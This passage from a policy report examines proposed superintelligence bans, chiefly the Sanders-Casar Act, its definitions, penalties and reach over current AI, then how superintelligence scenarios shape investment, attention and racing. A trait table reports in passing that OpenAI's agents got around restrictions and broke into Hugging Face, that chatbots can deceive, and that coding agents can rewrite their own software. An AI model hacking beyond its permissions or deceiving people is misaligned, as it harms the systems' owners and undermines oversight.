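The high bar also makes a ban hard to enforce. A regulator could confirm that a system met the definition only after someone had built it, so a ban on *development* has to take effect earlier. This is why the British and American bills both restrict "precursors". The UK bill uses the word for the resources and inputs that go into building superintelligence, and restricts them much as drug laws control the chemicals used to make drugs. The American bill uses it for traits of the AI itself. An inspector can count chips before a model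 exists, but can test for a trait only after someone has trained a model that might have it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The sponsors' description of what it bans became narrower between the two dates.

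| Wording | What the AI must do | Across how much |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Match or exceed human performance | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Sponsors' press release, 23 September | Exceed human performance | Most domains |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, contains the first version. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in Orlando Advocate, reprints the press release and contains the second. Both also count as superintelligence any AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

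The word "match" in the summary would have made any AGI an illegal superintelligence, since AGI only has to match humans. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

"Exceed" is clearer, but a judge would still need to know which humans to compare the AI with and how to count domains. Suppose experts divide cognitive work into ten domains, and an AI beats the best people in three of them: mathematics, programming and games. That is not "most" domains. If another expert splits each of those three into four parts, dividing mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and logic, for example, the AI now wins in 12 domains out of 19, or 63%, and legally becomes a superintelligence without any change in what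 it can do. The part about disempowering humanity has a different weakness, because whether an AI could do so depends on what it can reach as well as on how clever it is.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and that a system needs only one to be banned. The bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for internal use. The ban on possession matters because thousands of people keep copies of downloadable models, including researchers who study how dangerous those models are.

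A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has issued safety rules. Its reach depends on the threshold for "advanced." The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. Using that threshold for the pause would stop anyone from training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and took about twice that many operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A president could prolong the pause by being slow to appoint the department's leaders, or shorten it by having them issue weak rules within weeks.

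After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get approval from it before releasing the AI to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A scientific board would advise the department, which would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence and use export controls to stop others from building it.

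People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer might face prosecution for a trait that it suspected its system had but did not want.

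Severe penalties make vague wording harder to defend in an American court. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk" of physical injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, and the law's four example crimes gave them too little guidance. Deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would require a similar guess about a system nobody has seen. A court would probably find the listed traits easier to apply than that phrase.

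### Whether the bill covers today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this reading. The table covers five of the listed traits, as Reason and Roll Call describe them.

| Trait | Evidence about current AI | Does current AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI did 26% of Anthropic's research with little supervision in August, up from 1% in March | Yes, if automating part of the process is enough |
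| Gets around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Helps people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule this out for its models | Unclear |
| Deceives humans | A chatbot can bluff when a user asks it to play poker | Yes, if bluffing in a game counts |
| Modifies its own functions | Coding agents can rewrite the software that runs them | Yes, if "functions" includes that software |

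The research figures come from a September study by 22 researchers, some at AI companies, summarised in Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). The bill's scope depends heavily on how strictly "automate" is read. If an AI must do the whole research process, 26% falls well short, but if doing part of it is enough, the bill also covers software from the 2010s that tested different settings for a neural network and kept the best ones.

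Prosecutors would find the weapons trait difficult to prove. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards because it could not show that its models were safe, but a conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model was dangerous. Ambiguous test results would make convictions rare. Careful companies would still stop, because few executives would risk 20 years in prison, but careless companies might continue.

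Supporters of the bill have two replies. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and he praised the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That is a good answer for specialised systems, since software that reads chest scans has none of the listed traits. Miotti similarly argues for banning superintelligence but not "AI in general", which he considers vital for science and defence.

The sponsors also reply that they mean to cover some existing systems. In their press release, they describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, and Casar promises to "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people. The department could let a company keep a model once the company had removed the offending trait. Removing the ability to do AI research would be very hard, because an AI that writes good software can also write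 the software for training AI. A company would have to remove much of the model's ability to program.

The bill would therefore ban the leading general-purpose models in their present form, which people who think those models are already too dangerous may consider its best feature. But this makes the bill's title harder to justify, since a voter who supports banning a hypothetical machine has not necessarily agreed to ban the AI in a programmer's editor. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

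### When the word already means something else

The week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "encourage" superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general. He explained that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that government documents would use "super" instead, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar, who meant something different by "superintelligence," answered that experts were warning it could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it.

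The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces that Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies must now use the new term, but the legal definition of AI has not changed. The main definition in federal law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which includes spam filters. The order also asked for a proposed new definition within 60 days, by 28 November, but the proposal would not change existing statutes because only Congress can amend them.

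The order has little effect on the Sanders bill, since a court would use the bill's own definition, but it matters more for planning. An official who searches federal records for "super intelligence" will now find contracts for chatbots alongside any work on a system that might escape human control. An agency could spend a budget for "super intelligence preparedness" on office software without breaking any rule. Before the United States and China could agree to limits on "superintelligence", their negotiators would have to establish that they did not mean all AI.

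People who still use "superintelligent" in its old sense have to add words to make that clear. In *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist predicts that AI will soon be "genuinely superintelligent" and not merely superintelligent by executive order. The term "self-driving" had a similar problem. Tesla sold a feature called Full Self-Driving that needed a driver's constant attention, and in 2024 added "(Supervised)" to the name. Engineers could avoid the confusion because SAE International, a standards body, had already defined levels of automation from 0 to 5. Planners who specify an AI's features can avoid the same confusion, however politicians and advertisers use the label.

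### The White House Accord

On the same day as the order, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Despite its name, the Accord is a set of voluntary commitments about AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

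The Accord avoids the drafting problem by applying to named companies, whatever they build. An auditor inside OpenAI does not have to decide whether a model is a superintelligence before examining it. Bank supervisors similarly examine a large bank's new products without waiting for a law to define each one. But companies not on the list, such as a developer in China or a new company whose founders have just left one of the six, have made no commitments under the Accord.

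The companies can also withdraw these commitments, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A safety team and an auditor cost far less than a pause, so these promises are more likely to last, but keeping them would not stop any of the six companies from building superintelligence.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals has become law. Sanders and Casar, who sponsored the American bill, wanted it to be a top priority for Democrats if they won both chambers of Congress in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so they would have to introduce theirs again. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

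Days after the elections, Casar made a narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI). He said in an interview that a "skinny bill" on this might attract Republican support, according to Reason. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A new draft would have to state what share of the research AI may do. A limit of 25% would have seemed far off in March 2026, but Anthropic would have passed it by August.

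In the UK, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicts that this one will go little further.

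### Rules that tolerate a wrong guess

Any definition of a system that doesn't exist will be wrong somewhere, so the cost of a mistake matters more than perfect wording. Suppose a law's definition covers 40 models, of which two are dangerous. If the law requires reports and inspections that cost $2 million per model, wrongly covering the other 38 costs $76 million. If the law bans the models, and each would have brought $1 billion in benefits, the same error costs $38 billion. If the value of preventing a catastrophe is capped at $1 trillion, the ban has to cut the risk by at least 3.8 percentage points to justify its cost, while the reports and inspections have to cut it by only about 0.008 points.

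A light duty can therefore have a broad, crude trigger, such as training computation, while a burdensome one needs a narrow trigger backed by good evidence. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it does not ban those models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can designate a dangerous model below it or move the threshold as technology changes.

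Inspections alone would not stop a dangerous project. The September study of automated research proposes two measures that could, which are limits on how far a model may advance in a given period and agreements with data centres to halt particular projects. It also proposes mandatory reports on how much research AI does and independent auditors inside companies. None of these measures requires a definition of superintelligence. The limits would rarely affect anyone if AI progress slows, and would take effect without a new law if it speeds up.

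The researchers warn that badly designed rules for such powers could let a government slow every company except its favourite. This would be harder if the government had to publish the test for a halt, apply it to every developer and let companies appeal to a court. A time limit would also help, for example 90 days, after which officials would need fresh evidence to continue the halt.

Supporters of a ban can object that failing to catch even one superintelligence might kill everyone. On that view, the $38 billion is a fair price, and a legislature may decide to pay it. But it would then be deliberately banning many current models, and it should tell voters so. A cheaper option is to ban only superintelligence, as the Statement narrowly defines it, which would remove no existing products. The legislature could then use the reports, audits and temporary halts to catch a developer that is getting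 close.

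## Checking what the scenario does to the people who use it

People act on scenarios long before anyone turns them into plans or laws. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its failure leads customers to withdraw their money. A claim about the future has a performative effect when it changes behaviour in this way. The change can also stop the claim from coming true, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall. A superintelligence scenario might attract the money and researchers needed to build the technology, or alarm governments into preventing it.

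### How a promise becomes an obligation

The sociology of expectations studies how this happens with new technologies. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar who helped to found the field, described a cycle in 1993 that runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Funders and colleagues accept the promise and adopt it as a goal.
3. The goal becomes a requirement. The people who made the promise now have to deliver, and rivals who ignore it fear falling behind.
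4. Partial results support a new and bigger promise.

Computer chips are the standard example of a prediction that helped to make itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps setting out what suppliers had to achieve, and by when, to keep to the schedule. A supplier that missed a date risked losing its customers. But the roadmaps worked only because physics allowed smaller components. Drexler's molecular assembler also attracted attention and helped to win public money for nanotechnology, but nobody has built one.

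Investors cannot calculate the return on a technology that nobody has built. The sociologist Jens Beckert argues that they act instead on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they treat as if they were true. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the idea and calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined thing that people take for fact because they meet it in technical papers and expert testimony, not in a novel.

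The paper covers statements by people who promote AGI or warn about it, including blog posts and Senate testimony by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the statements by what they leave uncertain. Four uncertainties concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype lasts because nobody can disprove a promise that has no agreed definition or date.

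OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on when that happened, so the term already affected both companies' property rights even though AGI did not yet exist.

The paper is better evidence of how people word their promises than of what those promises cause. It cites the up to $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025, but does not estimate how much investors would have paid for the same products without talk of AGI. It gives no rule for choosing its texts, and it sometimes assumes that AGI is infeasible, which is the point in dispute. It also misdates an open letter of March 2023, placing it six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May.

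Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, offer a simpler explanation for much of the investment. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold the next year, to $25.2 billion. In their view, a product that people could try attracted the money, and the fast progress that followed made more people worry about catastrophe. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing companies with similar products and sales, only some of which promise AGI.

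### Distraction from present harms

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, argues that debate about future machines draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The people harmed include warehouse workers whose pace is dictated by software, and moderators traumatized by viewing violent material so that AI can learn to filter it.

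The charge has two parts, that catastrophe gained attention and that present harms lost it. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 12 hearings a year on present harms. If worry about superintelligence leads it to add eight hearings on that subject, it still holds 12 on present harms. But if it has time for only 12 hearings in total and gives four to superintelligence, the time spent on present harms falls by a third.

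*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test, and it found no consistent distraction among the public. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three surveys between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later surveys also how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

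The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent. In the first survey, people who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. The best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms came from the second survey, where the rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the larger third survey, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. People in that survey rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

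The survey let people rate every danger highly, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, so they have to choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same point and says the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Evidence on legislators is thinner, but what exists does not fit well with the charge that superintelligence distracts people from present harms. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from AI committees in 18 US states with research papers on AI risk. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, although 48% of the papers did. The committees still neglected some present harms, with only 16%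 of the reports mentioning environmental damage, compared with 38% of the papers. Superintelligence is unlikely to explain that neglect, since the reports did not discuss it.

Enthusiasm is a more likely explanation. The reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks and treated its spread as inevitable. Industry also had a lot of input. New Jersey's committee listed 35 outside contributors, 19 from industry and three from civic groups.

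*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found a similar pattern in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At the first, Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer but that its current systems could not. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems could not do it. Leach argues that such promises drew attention away from harms like automated scams and pollution. But one of the six hearings was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, both present concerns. Blumenthal also later co-sponsored the 2025 bill on evaluating advanced AI, so the promises did not turn him against regulation.

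National governments are the hardest case to judge. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but put its firmest duties on developers of the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues reply that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. One member of the Swoboda team works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, but anyone can check which bills the governor signed.

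As for funders, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute as a sign of the interest existential risk now attracts. The gift took money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded that work, which nobody has shown. The claim that the scenario distracts from present harms is therefore weak for the public and state committees, and unproven for national governments and foundations. Following the same committees and foundations over several years would tell us more than another survey.

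### Racing

Some scenarios give the first country to build superintelligence a decisive and lasting advantage. In a simple game with invented numbers, that assumption determines whether a country does better on average by racing or by holding back. Two countries each choose whether to race. If one races, there is a 20% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing, and if both race, the chance is 40%. If there is no accident, they divide 100 points. A country that races alone takes all 100 if its lead is decisive, but only 55 if its lead is modest, leaving 45 for the other. In either case, countries that make the same choice have equal prospects.

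| Average points | Both hold back | One races, the other holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive lead | 50 each | 80 for the racer, 0 for the other | 30 each |
| Modest lead | 50 each | 44 for the racer, 36 for the other | 30 each |

If the lead is decisive, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up with 30 points instead of 50. If the lead is modest, each does better by holding back. The risk of accidents is the same in both rows, so a government that accepts a decisive-lead scenario has accepted most of the argument for racing.

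The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, a reference to the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest minds at every task. That definition is closer to superintelligence. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover, and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. ThePrint reports that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said China was racing towards AGI and that countries first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

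RAND's Jim Mitre has warned that a crash programme might itself provoke China to race, and the history of the Manhattan Project supports his worry. The United States built the bomb because it feared that Germany would get there first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The scenario that had justified the project no longer held, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist to leave. Spies passed the project's secrets to Moscow, which helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949.

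It is much harder to show that AGI scenarios have changed what states do. The closest public equivalent to the commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that invoked the Manhattan Project. However, its purpose is to use AI in science, not to race to AGI as the commission proposed. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme that involves more than 15 federal agencies. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services, does not look like an attempt to race to AGI either. These public sources would not reveal secret programmes.

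The United States was already trying to stay ahead before the commission reported. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, weeks after the national security adviser called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Officials justified the controls by citing military uses and surveillance, so the controls are weak evidence that superintelligence scenarios influenced policy.

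Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission's next annual report urged a national effort on quantum technology because whoever leads in that field and in AI will control the encryption of the digital economy. The commission was now applying its racing argument to another technology. Congress created it to watch competition with China, so it will tend to see races, and the AGI scenario may have been more the occasion for its argument than the cause.

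Fear of losing control of AI has a clearer record. It was a main theme of the summit the UK government held in November 2023, when the UK also set up a state institute to test advanced models. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the summit's declaration.

### Who gains

O'Sullivan also argues that AI companies profit from talk of superintelligence even when it is frightening. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can justify a price that its present earnings cannot. If it adds that the invention might destroy humanity, it becomes the expert that officials must consult, and ordinary rules about working conditions look trivial. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called AGI "purely a marketing term", and Belsunces Gonçalves agrees. Hopeful talk can serve an interest too. Andreessen, who invests in technology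 companies, argues in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will cause deaths.

Some calls for limits, however, run against the speaker's own interest. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many such employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about agreements that, they said, stopped staff from warning regulators about safety. OpenAI would have little reason to prevent such warnings if it gained from every frightening statement about AI.

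This evidence doesn't rule out self-interest, because a limit that binds every company can protect the leader from rivals, and a company gives up little by signing a letter until a government acts on it. A reader learns more from what a company gives up, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model. Self-interested claims can also be true, so the motive is a reason to check them against an independent source.

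### Saving, investing and choosing a career

Expectations may also change private decisions. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many savers thought this way, borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. In a simple version of the standard theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in income + yearly chance of extinction.

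With impatience at 1%, expected growth at 2% and a negligible chance of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If savers came to expect growth of 10%, it would rise to 11%. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish pointed out that long-term real rates were low, and concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

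The formula assumes that everyone shares in the gains. In 2025 the economist Caleb Maresca modelled a world in which people receive AI's earnings in proportion to the wealth they hold when it arrives. In the model, people compete to build up wealth beforehand, and lenders demand higher interest because lending means giving up an asset that would earn a share. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

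Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would be expected to rise if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was near. But the number of releases is small, and other news also moves bond prices.

Some students took a forecast about AI into account when considering a specialty. In a survey of Canadian medical students after Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off it. In a British survey of 484 students, 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Intentions are weaker evidence than applications, and American hospitals still filled almost all their radiology training places. But if enough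 students had avoided the specialty, the forecast that radiologists would become obsolete would have helped cause a shortage of them.

Personal financial decisions based on a superintelligence scenario can be expensive. Suppose a 35-year-old expects superintelligence to make pensions pointless and stops saving $5,000 a year for the next ten years. At a 4% return after inflation, that person will have about $142,000 less at 67 if the world carries on much as before. A ministry that publishes a scenario should therefore state plainly whether it is a forecast, since some readers will use it for decisions it wasn't meant for.

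### A short checklist

Five questions bring out most of these effects. The table applies them to the commission's 2024 recommendation.

| Question | Answer for the commission |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the scenario? | A body created to watch competition with China. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military |
| What does it ask for? | Public money for a race, probably through contracts with AI companies |
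| Who pays? | Taxpayers, and everyone exposed to an accident if rivals hurry |
| What drops off the agenda? | Talks with China about limits, which would be awkward to hold during a declared race |
| Did anyone try the opposite scenario? | The recommendation does not consider a China that isn't racing, or a lead that doesn't last |

A record made before the exercise is the easiest way to see which work it displaces. A regulator can count how many staff work on each problem before its superintelligence workshop and again six months later. If two of the ten people who investigated biased hiring software now write papers on loss of control, the head of the agency can decide whether the shift was worthwhile. Without the first count, the agency may not notice the shift.

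Trying the opposite scenario takes more effort because people seldom write a good story for a view they reject, but they can borrow one. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, calls for an international halt or strict limits. Andreessen foresees abundance and opposes regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on present injustices, defends the right to refuse harmful systems even when they would work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp's story narrows the policies its readers will consider, and that the Distributed AI Research Institute's story can make reform look futile. They read one text per camp, so their findings may not hold for everyone in it.

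A planner can reassess a proposal under each of these stories and under the modest-lead version of the race. If a lead is worth only a few points, the case for a crash programme disappears, but officials would still want to know how capable Chinese models are, so tracking them would remain worth funding.
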